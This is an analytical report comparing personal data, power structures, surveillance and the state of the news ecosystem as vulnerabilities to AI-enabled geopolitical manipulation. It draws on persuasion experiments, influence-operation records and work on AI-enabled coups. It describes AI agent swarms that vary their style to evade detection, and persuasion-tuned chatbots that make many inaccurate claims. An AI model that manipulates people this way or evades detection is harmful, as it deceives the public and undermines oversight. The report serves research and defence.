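# Which Vulnerabilities Matter Most for AI-Enabled Manipulation in Geopolitics

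## How AI-enabled manipulation works and where a society can be weak

In AI-enabled geopolitical manipulation, governments and the firms and groups that work for them use AI to change what people believe or decide by means other than open argument. The tools are mostly language models and programs that generate images, voices and video. The target can be a foreign electorate, a government's own citizens or one official with a decision to make. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI in 147 of them, up from 41 the year before. EEAS does not watch every region or language, so these figures cover only what its analysts looked at.

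There is much less agreement about what leaves a society open to AI-enabled manipulation. Some people point to the personal data that outsiders can get, and others to the power that a few governments and companies already hold. Still others emphasize the capacity to watch people, or the poor state of the channels people get their news from. Comparing these answers requires first explaining what manipulation is and how an operation proceeds.

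### Manipulation, persuasion and influence operations

Manipulation is influence over beliefs or choices through deception, hidden pressure or the exploitation of a weakness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes it from rational persuasion by how each treats the target's ability to reason. Rational persuasion has open goals, offers relevant facts and works only if those facts survive scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly narrows a person's options and doesn't need to fool anyone.

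Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Influence Campaigns* that an operator can present true information in a manipulative way, so fact-checking catches only part of the problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on concealment, and describes the most dangerous manipulation as the kind whose target never fully realises how or why their judgement is shifting.

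In practice, harmful manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to do it. This also makes manipulation hard to measure. When a participant in an experiment changes their mind after talking to a chatbot, the cause may be a manipulative trick or an ordinary good argument, and Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for that reason. Much of the evidence cited on AI manipulation measures persuasion in general.

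An influence operation is an organised effort, usually with a hidden sponsor, to change what a public or an official believes or does. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) makes covert activity part of the definition. Among roughly 3,000 of the channels that appeared most often in the incidents it recorded, EEAS classed 9.5% as official or state-controlled outlets and the rest as covert.

A foreign operator has to win attention in another country's public debate and usually can't punish people who ignore it. A government that manipulates its own citizens is in a much stronger position, because it may own the broadcasters, license their competitors and run the courts. Russia targets audiences both abroad and at home. At home, according to EEAS, the authorities have used laws on foreign agents, extremism, treason and terrorism against more than 1,000 people and organisations. They have also introduced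 fines for searching for "extremist" content, and they restrict WhatsApp, YouTube and Telegram while promoting state-sponsored alternatives. A prison sentence is coercion rather than manipulation, but it removes people who would have contradicted the official story, so later manipulation meets less resistance.

The two kinds of effort often serve the same aim. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) describes the Chinese Communist Party's core objective as keeping the regime stable, and says the Party wants a favourable information environment at home and abroad for that purpose. States also use domestic methods abroad. What the EEAS calls transnational information suppression includes watching critics and their families in other countries until they censor themselves.

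Manipulation can also target individuals. Musulan and colleagues distinguish campaigns on public networks, which try to shift opinion around an event such as an election, from attacks on the private networks of governments, companies and banks, where the operator tricks particular people into giving up confidential information. An attack of the second kind may need to deceive only one person.

### The steps of an operation

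Security specialists describe a cyberattack as a "kill chain", a series of steps that a defender can try to break at any point. Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, applied the idea to propaganda, starting from Moscow's campaign in the 1980s to spread the rumour that the United States had created HIV as a weapon. Schneier's version has eight steps, which begin with finding the existing divisions in a society and include wrapping false stories around a core of fact, building audiences, hiding the source and denying involvement. A simpler version is enough for comparing vulnerabilities. The operator chooses targets, makes content, delivers it, gets people to believe it, and so changes a vote, a policy or a decision. Schneier warns that the steps overlap and can run out of order, so breaking one does not stop an influence operation the way it stops a network intrusion.

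**Choosing targets.** An operator needs to know which groups are angry, which people are persuadable and which officials matter. Musulan and colleagues report that it is now fairly easy to identify susceptible social media users from their behaviour, engagement and profile information. Language models do the reading and sorting that analysts used to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse the company found on its own Claude models, mentions operators who had Claude produce target databases and dossiers on political opponents.

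**Making content.** AI's benefit to operators is clearest here. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how readily models help with such work, describes current models as producing "persuasive, platform-ready content in dozens of languages at marginal cost". Models also make it cheap to personalise a message using what the operator knows about the recipient, but most operators seem to want volume instead. EEAS found that Russian and Chinese actors used AI to produce a steady stream of material, much of it low quality and often without a clearly defined audience. Operators also save on office work. Anthropic found operators using Claude to write doctrine manuals, employment contracts that demanded editorial loyalty, and scoring sheets for ranking their own staff.

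Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), so cheap text alone does not solve the problem of reaching them. AI does help people run fake accounts with invented biographies and generated faces. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) expects a larger change from "swarms" of AI agents that cooperate and imitate human social behaviour. In October 2026 that was still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components are emerging but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. That paper's definition requires the agents to have some autonomy, so a person running many accounts with a chatbot's help does not have a swarm.

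Chatbots have also become a channel for manipulation. EEAS suspects one Russian network of flooding the web with multilingual text so that language models will pick up its claims and repeat them. This tactic should be easiest in data voids, which are topics on which little reliable information exists yet.

In experiments, AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's stated views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory: people there hear competing opinions and face greater consequences for being wrong. The report found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation in the real world is widespread, or that it works better than what humans write. However, an operation can benefit without convincing anyone of a particular story. *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial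 intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025) describes a "liar's dividend": once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician who dismisses a genuine recording as fake becomes more believable.

**Changing a decision.** A new belief has no political effect until somebody votes, resigns or signs something because of it. This step is the hardest to observe, and AI's contribution to it is even harder to identify, because many other factors also affect elections and policies.

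### The four candidates

A vulnerability here is a condition in the target society that makes manipulation succeed more often or do more damage. All four candidates fit this definition, but they act at different steps.

Exposed personal data is information about identifiable people that an operator can already buy, steal or scrape. Operators can use it to choose targets and personalise content. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether using it also makes the message more believable.

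Surveillance capacity is the ability to collect and analyse information about many people continuously. It too helps an operator choose targets, and later in the chain it shows the operator who responded, so they can adjust. A state can also frighten people into silence just by letting them know it is watching.

"Power structures" refers to existing control over governments, state media, platforms and AI systems. This control mainly helps with delivery, the step where other operators struggle, because those who have it can manipulate people through channels they already own. It can also help at the last step, because a ruler who commands the institutions that make a decision has fewer people to convince.

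The information ecosystem consists of the news outlets, platforms, search engines and chatbots through which people learn about public affairs, and the trust people place in them. Its condition affects whether manipulation reaches people and whether they believe it. A planted story spreads further where newsrooms don't check it, and people believe it for longer where they don't trust the outlet that corrects it.

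These categories overlap. Surveillance, for example, produces personal data. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a single consultant working for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a system that draws data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. These dossiers are ready for use at the first step of an operation. Religious affairs intelligence work in China went from many teams of analysts to one office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, sees a drop in the cost of state surveillance but no change in whom governments target, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. If Klein is right, AI has so far enlarged an existing vulnerability rather than created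 a new one.

Power and the information ecosystem overlap in a similar way. A platform's owner decides how it ranks what users see, so the ranking involves both the owner's power and the information that reaches readers. A state broadcaster that carries planted stories also belongs under both headings. When an analyst attributes an incident to one vulnerability, the result therefore depends partly on how the analyst chose to classify it.

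### Three meanings of "matters most"

People who rank these vulnerabilities sometimes use different criteria. One person may rank them by how much harm each would cause if exploited, another by how often operators exploit them, and a third by how much harm a given amount of protective effort would prevent.

Vulnerabilities can easily rank differently depending on whether they are judged by how often they are exploited, how much harm they cause, or how easily they can be fixed. Suppose operators exploit one weakness every day with trivial results, and another once in ten years, when it deprives a country of a fair election. If a modest law would close off the first but nobody knows how to fix the second, a defender with a small budget might still do best to start with the first.

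Frequency is the easiest of the three to measure and probably the easiest to misread. EEAS found AI in 27% of its incidents, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites around 1% as the share of flagged misleading social media content classified as AI-generated. Both can be true, since the first is a share of whole incidents by suspected state actors and the second is a share of individual pieces of content from anyone. Access to data also skews the counts. X accounted for 88% of the material EEAS logged, which EEAS attributes partly to X's data being easier to obtain. Frequent attempts also don't imply successful ones. In tests of one model, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

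Ranking vulnerabilities by how much harm they cause requires evidence about effects, which is scarce. Ranking them by the return on effort to fix them also requires evidence about remedies, but this sense of "matter most" is closest to what a government has to decide.

### The Breakout Scale, and why reach is not effect

Investigators who uncover an operation want to judge how serious it is long before anyone could measure a change in opinion. Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for this purpose. It tracks whether a message spreads beyond the community where the operator first planted it.

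| Category | How far the message has spread | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | A pro-Chinese spam network to which only its own accounts reacted |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
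| Four | Mainstream media | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, from a fake Iranian-run site, that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

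A rating describes an operation at one moment, and operations can move up or down the scale. They rarely stay in Category Three for long, because a story that spreads on several platforms soon attracts reporters. Nimmo therefore considers this the stage when timely exposure is crucial.

The scale measures reach, the number and kind of people who come across a message. It doesn't measure whether the message changed their minds. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. Nimmo accepts this figure as proof of a big operation but not as a measure of impact. The figure left out every other platform and did not show how often any one person had seen the posts.

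Even a top-category rating can overstate an operation's effect. The same company organised two opposing rallies in Houston in May 2016 and invited one side to bring firearms, which puts the episode in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard by defining an operation's effect as the difference between what people did and what they would probably have done without it. Hardly any investigation of a live operation can establish what people would have done otherwise.

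The scale favours operations with visible reach, which matters for ranking the four candidates. Anthropic, which rates the operations it finds on this scale, reports that most of their content drew little or no real engagement and that the widest genuine reach came through state radio and television. An operator with a broadcaster can therefore start at Category Four whether or not any listener believes the programme, so these ratings will tend to make power structures look important. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek virality and misses those that build relationships, settle into a community or work through what an AI model tells its users. A message written for one minister from stolen personal data might never be seen by anyone else, and it would rate at the bottom of the scale unless the minister's decision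 became public and someone traced it back to the message.

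## The case for each vulnerability and what it predicts

The four answers come largely from different fields. Privacy scholars worry about personal data, AI safety researchers about the concentration of power, and propaganda researchers about where people get their news. Each argument is a chain of premises that starts with something AI makes easier and ends with a public or an official deciding differently, but the premise that might fail differs from one argument to the next.

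### Personal data

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in the Boston Review that "the more someone knows about us, the more they can influence us." The argument has several steps. What people search for, buy and post reveals their debts, fears and grudges. Companies collect and trade this data, so outsiders can get it. A language model can turn a profile into a message at almost no cost. A message that plays on a person's weakness works better than one written for everybody.

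*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits a person's decision-making vulnerabilities. But nearly everyone shares some weaknesses, and an operator can exploit those without knowing anything about the individuals targeted. Personal data should therefore matter most where people's weaknesses differ.

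In the University of Oxford's *A ticking time bomb*, Véliz also argues that collecting as much personal data as possible and keeping it indefinitely is reckless and dangerous for national security. In the Oxford Martin School's *We need to stop the data economy*, Véliz describes personal data as a toxic asset because every data point is a possible leak. A foreign intelligence service can buy or steal data regardless of why it was collected, including data a retailer gathered to sell shoes.

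Chatbots add a new kind of record, the stored conversation. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) argues that assistants that remember past conversations become more useful and harder to leave the longer someone uses them, and that a foreign company or government controlling this memory could nudge how large numbers of people think. The framework is conceptual, and Brcic leaves measurement to future work. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary by Matt Freear for the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the narrower claim that people reveal their attitudes to chatbots without meaning to, so a hostile state could learn a lot about a population from conversations stored abroad. But Freear suspects that the volume of generated material may be more disruptive than anything states do with it.

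Most of the doubt is about the last step, whether a good profile makes a message more effective, and experiments on this conflict. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, point out that data on individuals is patchy and goes out of date, and that what people buy is a weak guide to how they vote. A tailored message still has to compete for attention, and delivering it still costs money. People also dislike messages that are too obviously tailored to them. Campaigns don't even use all the targeting they already have, since most spending on targeted political advertising relies on a single criterion, such as gender.

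All of these points are about moving voters in bulk. They have little bearing on an operator who holds one official's medical file.

### Power structures

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the fact that rulers have always needed other people. States need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and staff the offices that apply the law. Any of these people can work slowly or refuse an order. If AI systems take over the work, a government can manage without their cooperation and has less reason to give them what they want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which need their taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them.

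In their account, competition between companies and between states is enough to drive this without anyone planning it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a deliberate version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which a small group, such as a head of state's circle or the leadership of an AI company, uses AI to seize power without first winning over the soldiers and officials that earlier coups required.

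Manipulation takes staff too. A ministry that wants a false story on the evening news needs editors, presenters and censors, and any of them might leak the instructions. If software writes the script and generates the presenter, fewer people know about the instructions or can refuse them, and the ministry still has a channel that people already watch.

However, a ruler who no longer needs people's cooperation has little reason to deceive them. The theory therefore fits best during a transition, when AI has made manipulation easy but rulers still depend on voters, soldiers or officials.

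*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegating decisions to AI does not establish a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Both objections apply most strongly to the argument's most extreme conclusion, that humans lose control permanently. They barely affect the modest claim, true long before AI, that a government with a broadcaster can manipulate more people than one without.

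A bigger problem is that this candidate explains domestic manipulation much better than foreign manipulation. An outside operator doesn't own the target country's television stations, so it has to buy, persuade or deceive somebody who does.

### Surveillance capacity

Watching people helps a government to silence its opponents and to aim its propaganda, and AI makes both cheaper.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the threat of protest has always limited what governments dare to do. A state with good enough AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on institutions. Silencing people this way is coercion rather than manipulation, so some of the harm people fear from surveillance is outside the scope of this report.

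Continuous monitoring helps propaganda mostly by providing feedback. It lets an operator see whether yesterday's message worked and what to try tomorrow, whereas a stolen database only describes people as they were on the day of the theft. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms of AI agents may run millions of small tests of different messages and spread whichever version gets the best response. A Lawfare podcast discusses documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas.

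In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian describes a "surveillance ratchet" that would keep surveillance growing. To infer more about one person, a company must collect more data about that person, and its AI tools also need data about many others. It can then sell this data to someone who wants to infer something else. Governments then find uses that nobody mentioned when the data was collected. US immigration authorities, for instance, have used medical and financial information that people had shared with the government on a promise of privacy.

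Venkatasubramanian also objects that an AI prediction assigns a person to a class and describes how that class behaves on average, which may not be how the individual will behave. This is a serious limitation for police who want to find the organiser of next week's protest. It matters much less to a propagandist, who can settle for a message that works on average in a group of 50,000. Intimidation does not require accuracy either, since people who hear about wrongful arrests may also become more careful.

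It is less clear that surveillance matters independently of power. A government that answers to independent courts may watch people closely but be able to do little with what it learns. Cross-country statistics can only partly separate the effects of surveillance from those of power.

### The information ecosystem

People judge a claim partly by who else seems to believe it, and Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to exploit this. Thousands of accounts with different personalities and writing styles can support the same claim. Readers then mistake them for independent witnesses and see agreement across political camps where there is none. A crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave alike, so agents that vary their slang and posting times could evade them.

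Influence operations can also corrupt the chatbots that people would use to check a claim. Schroeder and colleagues think operators have already begun to contaminate training data, because the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit. As people realise how much online speech may be AI-generated, they may trust all of it less and retreat into private groups. Some operators may even welcome exposure, since news of an operation also spreads doubt. In the extreme case, lasting doubt about courts and electoral commissions could make it acceptable to postpone an election. Seger and colleagues named the broader concern "epistemic security", meaning a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, share and assess reliable information.

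This position explains how an operator with no data on anyone and no power in the target country could still do harm, which is hard to explain under the other three.

It is unclear whether operators have managed this. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways conditional. They also cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content. The operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

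Schroeder and colleagues think this example shows the limits of human staff, who are expensive and slow to adapt, and they expect AI to remove those limits. A less alarming possibility is that the content stayed within that 1% because few other people wanted it, in which case producing it faster would not have helped it reach more people.

### The sceptics

Simon and Altay defend this second kind of explanation. They argue that the fear of AI flooding elections with misinformation depends on three things: AI has to help people who spread falsehoods more than those who publish reliable information, the falsehoods have to reach an audience, and the audience has to find them persuasive. They grant the first for the sake of argument. They call reaching an audience the main bottleneck, because attention is limited and voters already get more messages than they can take in. Extra supply matters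 only if demand was unmet or false content was scarce before. Simon and Altay see neither, because false content was already plentiful and most exposure to it is concentrated in a small fringe that goes looking for it.

Their evidence on persuasion comes from campaigns with far more money than a troll farm has. Kalla and Broockman analysed 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on Americans' choices in general elections. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If these professional campaigns achieve so little, a foreign website full of cheap text should achieve less.

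Simon and Altay also stress the importance of the source. A poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a sharp one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can hardly improve a source's reputation, even when it improves the picture.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that cheap content wins elections by itself, but it is a weaker reason for calm. Voters in American general elections hear from both sides and have a free press, so the experiments provide little evidence about a country where one side owns the channels. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems. They also assume that trusted sources behave well, asking why generated content from untrusted actors would confuse anyone if mainstream media and trusted influencers don't misuse AI. They accept that flooding is worrying where people are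 unsure whom to trust, and that generated content could have a stronger effect in data voids.

Their scepticism therefore weakens the case for personal data and the part of the information-ecosystem case that depends on volume. It somewhat strengthens the case for power structures and for protecting the sources people trust. Simon and Altay list voter disenfranchisement, attacks on journalists and state oppression among the threats to democracy they consider more pressing.

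Chatbots could make attention less of a bottleneck. Simon and Altay acknowledge that conversations with language models have changed people's opinions in experiments, although the participants were paid to have those conversations. They cite surveys in which the share of people using generative AI for news rose from 5% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, and they expect it to keep growing. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election already wants an answer, so an operator who can influence that answer no longer has to compete for the person's attention.

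### Does one vulnerability cause another?

Some proponents claim that the vulnerability they emphasize causes the others, so fixing it would fix the rest. The site of the festival HowTheLightGetsIn quotes Véliz as saying that "whoever has the data has the power". Shoshana Zuboff, the best-known critic of what she calls surveillance capitalism, makes a more detailed argument in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*, an essay that Movimento Europeo reprinted. As companies gather data, she argues, a gap opens between what people can know and what others can know about them. Profit-driven algorithms then spread false information and target people with it. Finally, those who hold the knowledge dominate society's institutions.

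As an example of one link in this chain, Zuboff cites a *Financial Times* report that Microsoft had a database of 10 million images, taken from the internet without anyone's knowledge, for training facial recognition. The database's users included two Chinese companies that supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where facial recognition systems keep Uighurs under constant watch. So exposed data helped to build surveillance capacity, but it did not create the power of the Chinese state, which could presumably have obtained images of faces elsewhere, for instance from the identity cards it issues.

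Often the causation runs the other way. A government with enough power doesn't need a data market, because it can order phone companies to hand over their records. Other links run in both directions. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) describes the crisis of trust as both a result of information operations and an aid to them. Schroeder and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which swarms endanger democratic norms and the quality of governance affects how well a society can contain swarms. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list the erosion of shared knowledge and the concentration of power as separate risks, but expect most real cases to combine several risks.

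These loops can make remedies backfire. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one part of society to restrain another may only shift the problem. If a state protects its citizens from harmful AI content by deciding what is acceptable, it gains power over how they understand the world, so fixing the information ecosystem would worsen the power structures.

Even if lost privacy did help to concentrate power, restoring privacy would undo this only if the power now had no other source. A company that grew rich on personal data, for example, doesn't become poor when a law stops it collecting more. Sienicki and Sienicki's rule for disaster scenarios also applies here: evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. The Xinjiang example is evidence for the step from data to surveillance, but it doesn't prove the step from surveillance to political power.

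### An invented example

The ranking depends heavily on the target. Suppose a foreign operator runs fake news websites that reach 10,000 people in a country of 10 million. The country's most trusted broadcaster, which a friend of the president has just bought, reaches 2 million. If the same false message sways 4% of the people who come across it on either channel, it sways 400 people through the websites and 80,000 through the broadcaster.

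If the operator also had personal data on every visitor, and personalised messages raised the effect by a tenth, from 4% to 4.4%, the websites would sway 440 people, 40 more than before. Even if personalisation convinced all 10,000 visitors, the total would be an eighth of the broadcaster's.

The broadcaster's lead doesn't depend on the 4%, which a sceptic would call far too high. At 0.1%, the broadcaster sways 2,000 people and the websites sway 10, so the ratio is still 200 to one. The information ecosystem can change the percentage itself. If rival newsrooms check the broadcaster's story and halve its effect from 4% to 2%, it sways 40,000 fewer people, which is 100 times the number the websites sway at 4%.

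The order reverses when one person makes the decision. Say the operator wants a contract to run a port, and a single official will either sign it or refuse. An audience of 2 million is now nearly worthless, because the broadcast has perhaps the same 4% chance of swaying the official as it has with anyone else. But the operator has bought records that reveal a secret gambling debt. A fake "old colleague" gets in touch and offers a discreet loan, and the official, now under an obligation, has a 30% chance of signing. Personal data was worth 40 people out of 10 million in the first case, and here it is the operator's best hope. (An open threat to publish the debt would be coercion, but it would exploit the same exposed data.)

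Power structures still matter in the second case because they determine how many people the operator has to compromise. Suppose the operator had to turn three members of a five-person committee and held equally damaging records on all five. If each member independently had the same 30% chance of giving in, the operator would succeed about 16% of the time. That is nearly half the risk of leaving the decision to one person, even though nobody's privacy is better protected.

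### What each position predicts

All of these positions are compatible with states using more AI and some of that use doing harm, so a rising count of incidents isn't evidence for one over another. The table lists predictions on which they differ.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | A message written from someone's real profile persuades clearly better than a good general one. Limits on the data trade reduce manipulation even if rulers and media stay the same. | Profiles add little, or operators who have them send everyone the same thing. |
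| Power structures | The same AI tools do the most damage in the hands of people who already own the channels, whatever the privacy laws. | Outsiders without a channel of their own achieve similar effects. |
| Surveillance capacity | When a government expands its monitoring, protest falls and propaganda improves afterwards, even though nothing else about the government has changed. | Repression comes first and monitoring follows, or monitoring makes no difference. |
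| Information ecosystem | An untargeted campaign works better where trust is low and reliable coverage is thin. Changing what a feed or chatbot shows people changes what they believe. | Campaigns do equally well or badly whatever the state of the news. |
| Sceptics | A large increase in AI-generated content leaves votes, and the audience for false news, roughly where they were. | Generated content measurably shifts opinion among people who did not seek it out. |

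Some findings will fit two rows because the candidates overlap. The most useful evidence comes from changing one condition while holding the others constant, for example by sending the same message with and without a profile, or by comparing the same government before and after it installs cameras. The sceptics' prediction is hard to confirm because a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one.

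The personal-data position also has a version that is hard to test, in which an operator uses the data to compromise a single official. Both have good reason to hide it, so a shortage of known cases is much weaker evidence against this version than a failed experiment is against the version about personalised advertising.

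## Experiments on whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

If the personal-data position is right, using a real profile should make a message clearly more persuasive. The largest test is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave AI models information about some participants but not others, and compared how far each group's opinions moved. The information increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Personal data looks more useful in some smaller studies, partly because they measured something different.

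Concern about targeted persuasion predates chatbots. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, became famous through claims that it had "microtargeted" voters in the 2016 EU referendum and US presidential election, using data taken from Facebook to help choose messages for them. These claims were not measurements of how anyone voted. Academics still disagree about microtargeting, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Some consider it unusually powerful, while others have found that its effects are small, limited to certain contexts, or nonexistent.

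### The largest test

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three online experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 distinct individuals. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in their own words. Most then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to move them towards one of 707 positions, which were balanced between left and right. Afterwards, participants rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between the people the models tried to persuade and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

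The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's starting rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. They also trained some models further on transcripts of earlier conversations, about half of which came with the participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how much the issue mattered to them. Finally, they gave the same details to a "reward model", a separate model that scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be, and used it to pick the best reply for each participant.

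Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points across all methods to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is probably real. But no method added more than one point in any of the studies, and several other changes added much more.

| What the researchers changed | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
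|---|---|---|
| Gave the model information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Used ten times as much computing power to train the model (a projection) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Told the model to argue with facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Added a reward model to freely downloadable models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Replaced the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 8.6 | 3.1 |
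| Let people converse with GPT-4.5 instead of reading a 200-word message from it | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting made models up to 27% more persuasive and post-training up to 51%. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned from its initial mass of text. The most effective method used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of one small model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an operator does not need access to the largest models.

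The reward model depended mostly on data about how people in general had responded to past arguments, and a profile of the individual added little. This gives some support to one part of the case for surveillance, the idea that feedback improves propaganda. However, feedback this good is hard to get. The researchers knew each person's opinion before and after the conversation, while an operator on social media usually sees only clicks and replies. A company that runs a popular chatbot is better placed because it has the whole conversation and could ask users their opinions.

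### Why a profile may add so little

Personalisation makes messages more persuasive only when people differ in what persuades them and the data shows how they differ. The gain is the average effect of sending each person the message chosen for them, minus the average effect of sending everyone the single best message.

Suppose an operator has two messages, one about jobs and one about fairness. Half the audience moves 10 points after the jobs message and 6 after the fairness message, and the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the jobs message moves people 8 points on average. With perfect profiles, the operator could send each person the more persuasive message and move everyone 10 points. If the profiles are right only 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, a gain of 0.4 points, which happens to be close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The gain disappears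 if the profiles are right half the time, and if they are right less often, sending everyone the same message works better.

Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories in which people differ little in what persuades them. But a gain of 0.4 points can also arise as it does in the example, where people differ a lot and their profiles are a poor guide to what persuades each of them. More intimate data would help an operator if the profiles are poor guides, but would be nearly useless if people respond alike. The experiments used opinions and demographic details, not debts, medical histories, location records or private messages, so they can't show which explanation is right.

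There is some evidence that inaccurate profiles make messages less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals, some of which the researchers deliberately tailored to the wrong kind of person. These consistently raised less than generic appeals. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the two studies. An operator who relies on the patchy commercial data that Simon and Altay describe will therefore sometimes send a less effective message than an untargeted one.

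Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to everything a participant types. The 0.43 points therefore measure what prior information adds to a conversation in which people already reveal something about themselves. Some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message may come from the chatbot tailoring its replies to what people say, although the experiments don't separate this from the effect of reading more arguments. If such tailoring does contribute, an operator who can get people to talk has less need to buy data about them.

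### Facts, accuracy and voters

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the chatbots' persuasiveness to the number of factual claims they made. The researchers used GPT-4o to count checkable claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Chatbots instructed to use facts were more persuasive than those instructed to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion is strong (0.77), but it comes from comparing only eight prompting strategies, and the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

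Accuracy fell as the models made more claims. Across the three experiments, 81% of the 466,769 claims were more accurate than not. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. The reward model also made the freely downloadable models slightly less accurate.

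The false claims were probably a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a large model to make facts up, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase. This is a fairly weak test because the rise was so small. But in the wider data, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

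This is still a concern because nobody can scrutinise 25 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes. The combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to persuade best moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. Those conversations contained about 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate. An operator who only wants to win the argument would produce a lot of false information without setting out to lie. This exploits people's difficulty in checking what they hear, which is a vulnerability in the information ecosystem more than one created by personal data.

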